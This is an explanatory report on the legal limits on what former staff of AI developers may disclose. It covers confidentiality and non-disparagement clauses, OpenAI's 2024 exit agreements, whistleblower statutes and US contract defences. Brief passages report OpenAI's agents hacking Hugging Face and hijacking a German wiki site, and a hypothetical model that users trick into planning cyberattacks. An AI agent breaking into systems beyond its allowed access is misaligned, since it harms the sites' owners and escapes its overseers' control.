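# What Former Directors and Employees of AI Developers May Lawfully Reveal

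## What restricts a person who leaves an AI developer?

Former directors, employees and contractors of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often know things about the safety of AI systems that outsiders cannot check. Contracts, duties of loyalty and trade secret law limit what they may say after they leave. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to some recipients, and courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would hide wrongdoing. The rules differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and most of them are older than the AI industry.

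Suppose a researcher resigns from an AI developer knowing that it released a model without first running a safety test it had promised in a published policy. The researcher is a departing insider: a director, employee or contractor who has left an AI developer or is leaving one. The skipped test is a governance failure, a breakdown in how the company oversees safety. Other examples are misleading the board and punishing staff who raise warnings internally. Whether the researcher may tell anyone depends on what they signed, what they want to say and whom they want to tell.

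### What binds the researcher

Technology staff commonly sign a confidentiality agreement when they join a company. This contract, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids them to disclose specified non-public information, which can be defined very broadly. The agreement that the engineer Xuechen Li signed on joining xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, covered ideas, processes and data as well as trade secrets and source code, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. Read literally, those terms cover both the results of a safety test and the procedure for deciding whether to run it. The duty of confidentiality continues after an employee resigns. A law firm's commentary, Beck Reed Riden's *xAI files amended complaint against OpenAI*, describes xAI agreements that forbid staff to keep or disclose company materials after employment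 ends.

A hiring contract may also contain a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a clause can cover true statements and facts already public. Some of Google DeepMind's London staff have one that continues after they leave, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting. Google says it does not enforce the clause against former employees and has changed the terms for new hires. Staff also want the clause removed from existing contracts.

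An exit agreement typically contains a general release, in which the leaver gives up legal claims against the employer, and it may add new promises of silence. Nobody has to sign one, so companies offer something in return, usually severance pay. A harsher inducement is letting the leaver keep vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units that the employee has already earned. Access to a tender offer, a company-arranged sale in which holders of private-company equity can turn it into cash, gives the company similar leverage. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers put vested equity at stake, which for the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo meant about $1.7 million, according to Gantt on the labour-law site OnLabor. McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, called tying exit agreements to vested equity "highly unusual" and wrote that Anthropic had never done it.

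The remaining restrictions apply even to someone who has signed nothing. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally for another's benefit. Directors owe it to their organisation, so it matters much more to a board member who learns of the skipped test than to the researcher. British employees do, however, owe a duty of confidentiality as a normal part of the job, and LexisNexis describes whistleblowing as an exception to it.

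Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner can sue, and in the United States prosecutors can also charge theft, which carries up to ten years in prison. Under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, in govinfo's *Title 18*, the accused must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be injured. A warning to a regulator seems unlikely to involve that intent, but a civil suit does not require it.

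Lawyer-client privilege lets a client, here the company, keep confidential legal advice out of evidence. It protects communications but not the underlying facts. If a memo asked the company's lawyers whether it could skip a test, the memo is privileged, but the fact that nobody ran the test is not.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | When it ends | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-stage confidentiality agreement | Employees and contractors who signed it | On the date it states; often it has none and lasts while the information stays secret | The company |
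| Exit agreement | Only leavers who signed it | On the date it states, if any | The company, by suing or by withholding the promised benefit |
| Fiduciary duty | Directors and senior officers | Mostly on leaving the post, though the duty not to misuse confidential information continues | The organisation, and in some cases shareholders or a public official acting on its behalf |
| Trade secret law | Anyone who received the secret under a duty to keep it | When the information becomes public or its owner stops protecting it | The owner; prosecutors in criminal cases |
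| Lawyer-client privilege | The company's lawyers, and staff who took part in the legal advice | When the company waives it | The company, as client |

A company can enforce several restrictions at once. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li alleged breach of the hiring agreement and of a termination certificate, in which a departing employee confirms compliance with that agreement. It also alleged misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud. xAI accuses Li of taking secrets to a rival, which is very different from warning someone about a skipped test. Still, a researcher who copied files before leaving could face a similar combination of claims, and a defence to one claim does not defeat the others.

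### What the researcher wants to say

Opinions are the least restricted kind of content. "I no longer trust this company to test its models" reveals no secret, so confidentiality agreements and trade secret law don't cover it, and only a non-disparagement clause could prohibit it. Two weeks after leaving Anthropic's safety team, Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety and that humanity may not survive the result. The evidence was public, consisting of published incident reports and a former manager's statement putting the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The essay comes closest to inside knowledge where Benton writes that many former colleagues are "terrified". Opinions can also reveal facts, and "I stopped trusting the cyber tests in March" discloses nearly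 as much as the underlying fact would.

Confidentiality agreements normally exempt facts that anyone can already find, and a trade secret stops being one when it is published. A non-disparagement clause may have no such exemption. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that OpenAI's 2024 exit papers would have stopped leavers from criticising the company even using publicly known facts. Confirming a rumour may also reveal something new and confidential, for example if a newspaper has reported that a test never ran and the person who should have run it says "that's right".

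Most of the hard cases concern non-public facts about governance, such as a company's decision to skip a test, who made that decision, and what the board heard. A broadly worded confidentiality agreement covers these facts. Trade secret law may well not, because it requires that information have economic value from being secret, and it is far from clear that an embarrassing decision has any value to a competitor.

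Technical secrets include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and the layout of a company's computing systems. Contract and trade secret law both apply fully to these secrets, and the public has the least need to know them. But the same document can contain both technical secrets and information about the company's conduct. A test plan, for example, shows both that the company scheduled a test and how to attack the model. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of this information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

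### Who is going to hear it

The researcher's own lawyer is the safest person to tell, because a lawyer must keep the conversation secret and can separate the governance facts from the technical ones before anyone else sees them.

Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws to protect reports to public authorities, such as regulators and prosecutors. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who report violations of law to a government agency or inside the company. In the UK, the researcher would look for a prescribed person, a body that regulations name as a recipient of whistleblowing reports on stated subjects. The law often protects reports to the employer too, but someone who has left has mostly lost that channel.

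An outside evaluator is a private organisation that tests AI systems or checks companies' safety work, such as METR, which Benton was about to join. The law treats an evaluator much like any other outsider, even though it has the expertise to understand a safety problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said after the OpenAI dismissals that California protects disclosures to government, to law enforcement and within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosure to an external safety group and thought there probably should not be one. Companies do sometimes invite evaluators in. Nolan reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Telling an evaluator a fact can therefore be part of an employee's job during an approved review, and telling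 it the same fact a week later can be a breach of contract.

Public disclosure means making information available to the press or the public rather than reporting it to the employer or an authority. It generally has the weakest protection and is irreversible.

### Three forms of legal help

People who say that the law "protects whistleblowers" may mean any of three things, and they are easy to confuse.

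A clause may be void, which means the company cannot rely on it. A protected disclosure is a report that a whistleblower law shields because of its content, the speaker's belief and the audience. Under the UK's *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996), the report must qualify by its content and a worker must make it in one of the ways the Act allows. Section 43J, in *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), makes any agreement between worker and employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" such a disclosure, but the rest of the agreement survives. The wording in Ireland, an EU member, is slightly broader, because section 23 in the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) also voids terms that merely restrict protected disclosures. American law starts from freedom of contract. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, adults can usually sign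 away whatever rights they like unless the contract would violate an important public policy, and an employee often cannot predict how a court will apply that exception.

Immunity removes liability for a disclosure. The main American example is section 1833 of the federal criminal code. It covers a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosing a trade secret in a court filing made under seal.

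The third form is compensation for retaliation, meaning harm done to someone because of a protected disclosure ("detriment" in UK law). The person sues the employer or complains to an agency, and may win money or the old job back. For someone who has already left, retaliation is more likely to mean withheld equity or a bad reference, and a given statute may not cover former employees.

Suppose that, a week before leaving, the researcher suspects that the company has deceived its customers and gives the test plan, which contains trade secrets, to a state attorney general's office in confidence. Section 1833 protects the researcher from liability under trade secret law. If the company finds out and cancels the researcher's final bonus, section 1833 provides no remedy, because it creates no claim for retaliation. The researcher would have to seek a remedy under another law, perhaps California's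 Labor Code. Section 1833 also does not void the confidentiality agreement. Its immunity covers only claims under "Federal or State trade secret law", so the researcher would need a different defense to a claim for breach of contract.

A clause that would fail in court can still deter people from speaking, because few want to be the test case. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one DeepMind employee who thought the London clause was meant "to basically intimidate people," whether or not Google could enforce it.

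### Why insiders matter

Much of what the public learns about safety incidents comes from the companies that had them. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad American duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and a new California law requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess certain extreme risks. These narrower duties may not cover a company that sees something alarming in a test.

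Outsiders sometimes discover what a company has not disclosed. As Nolan recounts, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it. But a hijacked website leaves traces on the internet, while only people inside a company know that a test was never run.

The other reason is that many of the risks people fear don't involve breaking the law. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) takes the letter as its starting point. Bullock and Arnold give the example of a company that finds, in its own evaluation, that users can trick its new model into planning cyberattacks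 that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, releases the model and misreports the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, and doubtful whether an employee fired for reporting it to the government would have had any legal recourse in mid-2025. California has since enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but Gantt explains that it protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a breach of the Act or a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

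The researcher with the skipped test is in a somewhat better position because the company made its promise publicly. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceptive safety claims, so breaking a public promise may violate the law, whereas quietly changing internal plans would not.

### What companies may fairly protect

Companies have reasons for confidentiality that the public shares, the clearest of which is competition. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights and algorithms by hiring one person with access to them, and developers would have less reason to pay for research. In its suit against Li, xAI alleges that the secrets could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025).

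Security is an even stronger reason to limit disclosure, since it does not depend on anybody's profits. Publishing how a model helps with a weapon can help others reproduce the capability. Even a disclosure without technical details may be risky. If the researcher announces that the company never tested its released model for help with biological weapons, people who want such help learn which model to try. This is a reason to tell an authority before the public.

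Personal privacy can restrict disclosure because governance failures involve people. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. A full public account of the dispute would also expose that employee, whoever is right.

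Companies and safety work also depend on candid internal discussion. Dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the London non-disparagement clause, and some invoked Orwell's *1984*. People speak that openly when they expect their names not to be repeated outside the discussion.

These interests are strongest for technical secrets. They give little support to a ban on stating opinions or public facts. A non-disparagement clause that imposes such a ban mainly protects the company's reputation, though a mutual clause can help two sides settle a dispute. The skipped test falls between technical secrets and public facts. Competitors would gain almost nothing from learning of it, and the security risk lasts only until somebody runs the test. The company's best argument is probably that disclosure discourages candour, because engineers who expect every written doubt to reach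 a newspaper will stop writing their doubts down.

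## What did OpenAI's exit agreements require, and what became of them?

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published OpenAI's exit papers in Vox. They are the fullest public record of what an AI developer has asked departing staff to promise. The standard paperwork OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned was a separation letter and a contract headed "General Release".

The letter mainly concerned units, the share-like stakes that often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Anyone with vested units would lose them unless they signed a release of claims within 60 days. Staff had accepted this condition in the agreements that granted them the units, before they could see the release. OpenAI's release had 25 numbered clauses and did much more than end the signer's right to sue, which is all most people would expect a release to do.

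### The clauses

Under clause 1, departing employees who signed kept their vested units but got no severance pay or anything else in return. In effect, OpenAI was asking them for new promises in exchange for pay they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The release in clause 6 covered everything that happened up to the date of the agreement. Departing employees gave up claims for wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing, including claims they did not yet know they had, except where the law forbids such a waiver. If OpenAI had demoted a researcher for complaining about a skipped safety test, signing would have waived the researcher's right to sue over the demotion, as far as the law allowed. The release would not have covered later retaliation.

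Clause 5 made one exception, which let a leaver file charges with, give information to and take part in investigations before "any state or federal agency". It isn't quite clear whether this covers a tip sent before any investigation has begun, but the researcher could probably have reported the skipped test to the Federal Trade Commission. The exception did not mention foreign regulators, outside evaluators or newspapers. The leaver also waived any money that an agency might win on their behalf. Insiders later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

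Clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban also protected the company's officers, directors and equity holders. It had no exception for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper, in a passage Willison quotes, described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life. A lawyer could argue that sober criticism of a safety decision is not "calculated to harm" anybody's reputation, but a departing employee who relied on that argument risked losing their equity.

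Clause 10 required leavers to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell only their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and were liable if a parent or spouse disclosed anything. The clause made exceptions for legal compulsion, sexual harassment and labour-law rights that nobody can sign away. It did not cover the agreement's existence, but without revealing a term, leavers would have found it hard to explain why they could not criticise OpenAI. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised the company was content or had agreed not to criticise it.

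Clause 12 restated the employee's duty of confidentiality. Its examples of proprietary information included policies, operational procedures, staffing and practices, which would cover most governance failures. The employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose proprietary information. The confidentiality agreement the employee had signed on joining also stayed in force.

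Former employees who signed could still lose their units, because clause 11 let OpenAI recover them, along with damages and lawyers' fees, if it proved a breach. Clause 20 sent disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal costs.

Departing employees had little time to review the terms. The letter allowed 60 days, but under clause 24 the release became void unless they signed it within seven. Vox found two cases in which former employees asked for more time and met resistance. A company representative told one of them that failing to sign "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

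### Cancelling units and blocking their sale

Because OpenAI was a private company, former employees could sell their units only in a tender offer, and OpenAI decided when to hold one. Under the holding company documents that Vox also obtained, holders lost their vested units if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer. Another provision worried staff because it might let OpenAI buy units back for "fair market value" whenever it chose, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024).

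Cancellation is the cruder and riskier of these powers, because someone who has just lost $2 million has a strong reason to sue. Exclusion from tender offers is less conspicuous. When one departing employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel the units and instead wrote that people who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". The employee would still own the units but might not be able to sell them for years. As Piper pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

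The company could also let former employees sell, but on worse terms. In at least two tender offers, according to the CNBC report, former employees could sell at most $2 million of units while current employees could sell $10 million, and former employees typically had to wait months longer. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier offerings also penalised people who had joined competitors. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That may well be true, but it doesn't address the limits on how much they could sell.

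These powers also applied to people who had signed everything. Former employees depended on the company's goodwill until they had sold all their units. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that current and former staff were concerned about OpenAI's power to decide who could take part in sales.

### One who refused and two who signed

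Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and did not sign the exit agreement. Published estimates of the equity at stake run from about $1.7 million to nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo's own account gave no dollar figure, but described the units as hard to value and probably worth at least 85% of the family's net worth. Kokotajlo refused in order to stay free to criticise the company, without yet knowing what there would be to say. Even after refusing, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from the start of the job.

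When Vox first reported the policy, OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Futurism that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Futurism thought this contradicted Kokotajlo, who believed he had lost his equity. Both could be right, because Kokotajlo's 60 days had not run out when OpenAI changed course on 23 May, and the promise it made then also covered people who had refused to sign.

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, was bound by one of the agreements until the company lifted it. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post about who was still silenced, Hilton called it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued such agreements so widely and with such aggressive tactics. Hilton also thought that suing a critic would have made the company look terrible, so the agreement's effect depended mainly on how constrained people felt. Some may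 have felt very constrained, while others may never have noticed the clause.

Beth Barnes, who went on to lead research at the evaluator METR, also signed. Barnes assumed at the time that the clause could not cover true and reasonable criticism, and later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Barnes did not recall considering the financial penalty, but did give some weight to keeping a reputation for honouring signed agreements, so that AI companies would trust Barnes with confidential information. A court ruling against the clause would not have removed that concern.

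### What OpenAI withdrew

Vox's first article appeared on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X for the provision about cancelling equity and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier.

Four days later Vox published the signed documents. Altman had signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023, Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman's signature shows that he approved papers containing these powers, but not that he had read the clauses, which sat in long corporate documents, or knew what staff were telling departing employees. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the letter was short and stated the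 60-day condition plainly. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

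The wording of the emails varied. In some, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covers the whole document. In others, it released recipients only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". Non-solicitation clauses restrict recruiting a former employer's staff or customers. The table shows how this affected a person who had signed the standard release.

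| Term | Position after the 2024 changes |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement | Lifted, unless the clause was mutual |
| Loss of vested units for not signing | OpenAI promised never to cancel them |
| Exclusion from tender offers | Not covered in May; OpenAI announced equal access for former staff in June |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Lifted only if the email covered the whole agreement or OpenAI gave permission |
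| Waiver of legal claims | Still in force under the narrower email |
| Confidentiality of company information | Still in force under the hiring agreement, whichever email the person received |

One former employee who received the release wanted to say so publicly, but realised that doing so would disclose the old agreement, which the secrecy clause prohibited. The person wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission and got it. Other former employees may have stayed quiet instead of asking.

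Barnes questioned, on more technical grounds, whether OpenAI's email could amend the agreement, since clause 19 requires both sides to sign any amendment and the email came only from OpenAI. But clause 19 does not require two signatures for a waiver, so the email may count as a waiver of the non-disparagement clause. That reading would help former employees who want to criticize OpenAI but hurt those who want to disclose confidential information, because under clause 19 waiving one provision does not waive any other unless the company expressly says so.

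For safety disclosures, the last row of the table matters most. After May 2024, a former OpenAI researcher could call the company's testing careless, but revealing that a particular test never ran, and who decided to skip it, could still breach the hiring agreement. Barnes considered confidentiality agreements a bigger obstacle to safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses, because non-disparagement clauses make a difference only when the critic relies on public information. Barnes also pointed to informal penalties, such as a company losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

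### The search for people still bound

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* included an incomplete list of former staff and estimated that more than 500 might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The list included people in senior posts at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes, and the paper expressed doubt that anyone could credibly evaluate OpenAI while contractually barred from criticising it.

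Their proposal borrowed from the "warrant canary", a standing notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the notice disappears, readers can infer that the company may have received one. Similarly, former employees who were free to speak would say so, which would make it easier to notice who remained silent. Several people came forward, some to say that they had never signed anything.

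Silence turned out to be weak evidence, though. Hilton suggested several innocent reasons for it, including that many people did not want to attach their names to a controversy or criticise a former employer. Piper, who joined the discussion, was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the clause widely. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the change all reported being released afterwards, and many others confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get one but could be released if they asked. Piper's account is better evidence than the count of five because people were speaking in private, but it still depends on who chose to get in touch.

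The release did not cover mutual clauses, in which the company also promises not to criticise the leaver. Piper named Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as someone who had one, and thought that Anthropic's leaders, several of whom came from OpenAI, probably did too. Hilton guessed that the exception covered the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If so, the release left out some of the people who knew most about how OpenAI was run. Unlike ordinary leavers, who had seven days to sign, they had presumably bargained for something in return.

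### Other developers, and OpenAI since 2024

Anthropic's terms came to light in the same period. McCandlish wrote that the company had by default included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had begun removing them in June 2024 because they conflicted with its mission. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, even if a confidentiality clause had previously prevented it, so at least some of these agreements may have been secret. Anthropic would continue to honour mutual agreements. Employees who refused Anthropic's terms when they left lost a severance payment they had not yet received, whereas those who refused OpenAI's stood to lose wages from years of past work.

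News reports can easily obscure the distinction between vested and unvested equity. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the researcher Jacob Coxon had given up equity to leave Anthropic. Kanchwala (2026) explained in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon had resigned two months before the stock options would have vested. Employees who leave normally lose their unvested options, whether they plan to criticise the company or praise it. The prospect of losing them is a reason to delay resigning, but it gives the company no leverage over what someone says after leaving.

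Anthropic has since become a public company, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts its value at about $1 trillion. Once staff can sell their shares on the market, usually after a waiting period, an employer can no longer punish them by excluding them from a tender offer. The same is true at Google and Meta, which have been listed for many years.

Google has said little about exit terms beyond its response to the dispute over the clause in its London employment contracts. One former OpenAI employee said they had a non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, Google's parent, and called it "way more normal" because it had a time limit. The public record on xAI consists mainly of lawsuits, such as the one against Xuechen Li, which show little about what the company offers people in return for not criticising it. Meta does not appear to have published any exit terms for its AI staff.

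The money at stake at OpenAI has grown. In August 2025, current and former employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares to investors (Fortune, 2025). More than 600 of them took part in the October sale, and each could sell up to $30 million, according to Allocations, an investment-services company that cites Reuters. Former staff could therefore sell, though the total does not show whether OpenAI prevented anyone from selling. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the company also stopped making new employees wait a year before any equity vests, so even someone who resigns after a few months may now have vested equity to protect.

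Allocations also cites a CNBC report from June 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public. Going public would eventually end the company's control over sales of its shares. No exit agreement that OpenAI used in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. In 2024, OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, but it did not publicly promise to remove the clause that kept the agreement itself secret.

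## Are non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses enforceable in the United States?

No court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreements, so the legal advice Barnes received, that hers was probably unenforceable, is untested. Under the principle of freedom of contract, American courts usually hold adults to what they sign, even a promise of silence with no end date. In *Coady v. Harpo* (1999), a former producer of Oprah Winfrey's television show wanted to write about working there, although she had promised to keep the company's business confidential permanently. An Illinois appeals court upheld the promise. Agreements not to compete usually need a time limit, but the court did not require one here because the producer could still work as a journalist wherever she liked.

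To escape such a promise, a departing insider needs either a defence from ordinary contract law or a statute that overrides the contract.

### What the leaver got in return

A promise binds only if the other side gave something for it, which lawyers call consideration. Severance pay counts, and courts rarely ask whether the amount was generous, but giving people what the company already owes them does not. OpenAI's 2024 release is vulnerable on this point because signers received nothing beyond units they had already earned. The company could answer that staff had agreed to sign a release when they accepted the units. That seems a fair defense of the waiver of legal claims, but a much weaker defense of the ban on criticism, which few people expect in a release.

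Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), raises a similar point about the severance agreement she signed in 2017. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta would not reimburse her for more than $300,000 in approved business expenses, or let her keep health coverage for herself and her two young children, unless she signed. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. A sum of that size probably counts as consideration even if Meta already owed her the expenses, which may be why her lawyers rely more on duress.

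### Pressure, unfairness and vague terms

Duress means a wrongful threat that leaves someone no reasonable alternative to signing. Wynn-Williams says she was still dealing with complications from a life-threatening childbirth when Meta fired her, so the threat to her health cover could well persuade a judge. But a person who signs under duress can lose the right to object by keeping the money for years, and she sued almost nine years after signing.

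Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. California judges consider both how the parties reached the agreement and its terms, and the more unfair one is, the less unfair the other has to be. OpenAI's release looks unfair in both respects, because departing employees had only seven days to sign and the company did not promise in return not to criticise them.

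Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a clause because nobody can tell what it forbids. Jessica Denson, who worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had promised not to reveal anything Trump considered private and not to criticise him, his family or any of their companies. In 2021 a federal judge in New York refused to enforce these promises against her. They covered hundreds of companies and had no end date, and Denson could not have known what was safe to say. OpenAI's non-disparagement clause is open to a similar objection, because few departing employees could have named all the equity holders it protected.

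### When public policy outweighs the contract

Public policy is the most important contract defence for someone who wants to reveal a governance failure. Many courts apply section 178 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement has no legal force of its own, but judges often follow it. Under section 178, a court will not enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if a public policy against the term "clearly" outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

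The court considers three factors in favor of enforcement: what the parties could justifiably expect, what anyone would forfeit if the term failed, and any special public interest in enforcing it. It considers four factors against: how strongly legislation and past decisions support the policy, whether refusing enforcement would further that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct is connected with the term. Because the policy must "clearly" outweigh the contract, the company wins a close case.

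*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), an oil dispute, shows the test at its most favourable to the person who speaks. A surveying firm had promised to keep its results confidential. It found that its client's well ran under a neighbour's land and told the neighbour's side. The client sued for breach of contract and lost. The federal appeals court reasoned that enforcing the promise would frustrate the policy of encouraging people to disclose crimes. The firm had told a private party with a direct interest, without involving any official.

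The facts of *In re JDS Uniphase* (2002) are closer to the position of AI staff. Investors were suing a Californian fibre-optics company for fraud, and their lawyers wanted to interview former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements. The federal court held that the agreements could not stop them from helping to investigate alleged wrongdoing. The agreements still protected trade secrets and other information that was confidential for genuine business reasons.

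Mary Cafasso suspected that her employer, a General Dynamics subsidiary, was cheating the US government, and copied almost 11 gigabytes of files before leaving. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court did not decide whether public policy ever excuses a whistleblower who breaks such an agreement. It said that any such exception would require the whistleblower to show why taking the documents was reasonably necessary, and that nobody could show this for files copied in such bulk.

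For the researcher who knows that a company skipped a promised safety test, a confidential report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the best chance under section 178, because the law already forbids companies to deceive consumers and the FTC needs information to enforce it. A 2023 FTC memo called contract terms that impede its investigations contrary to public policy and unenforceable, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The memo does not bind courts, but a judge would probably give it some weight.

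Telling an outside evaluator is riskier. *Lachman* helps only if the researcher can show something like a crime, and the neighbour in that case was the victim of the stray well, whereas an evaluator is not a victim of the skipped test. Telling a newspaper is riskier still, since a court could ask why a report to the FTC would not have served the same purpose. If the company never publicly promised the test, the researcher may also struggle to name a policy "manifested by legislation or judicial decisions", as the Restatement requires. Californian courts could at least cite SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess extreme risks.

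### The SEC's rule and the complaint about OpenAI

A confidentiality agreement can itself violate Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. The rule forbids any action that impedes a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality form, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the form had stopped from contacting its staff.

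GAO found that by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 actions over efforts to impede reporting. The 11 it brought in fiscal year 2024 were the most in any year. J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid the largest penalty, $18 million, but that was over agreements with clients, and penalties over employee agreements have usually been much smaller. These penalties do not compensate the employee, and the SEC cannot reverse a dismissal.

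The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award. Such an award is a share of the penalty that the SEC pays to people whose information leads to a successful case. The SEC reasoned that people are less likely to report if they have given up the award.

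In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI asked the SEC to investigate the company's agreements. In their letter, they alleged that the agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and lacked an exemption for reporting securities violations. They asked the SEC to inspect all the relevant agreements and fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already changed its exit process.

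The allegation about awards looks strongest, because Monolith paid a penalty for a waiver very similar to the one in the release that Vox published. The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements. That is weak evidence about the merits, because the SEC normally keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without an announcement.

Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its terms did not change the law that had allowed it to propose them. Rule 21F-17 is a narrow exception to that law. It protects the researcher who knows about the skipped test only when talking to the SEC, and only if the omission may have misled investors, for example because the company had told them that it tests every model before release.

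### California's limits, the Speak Out Act and the labour board

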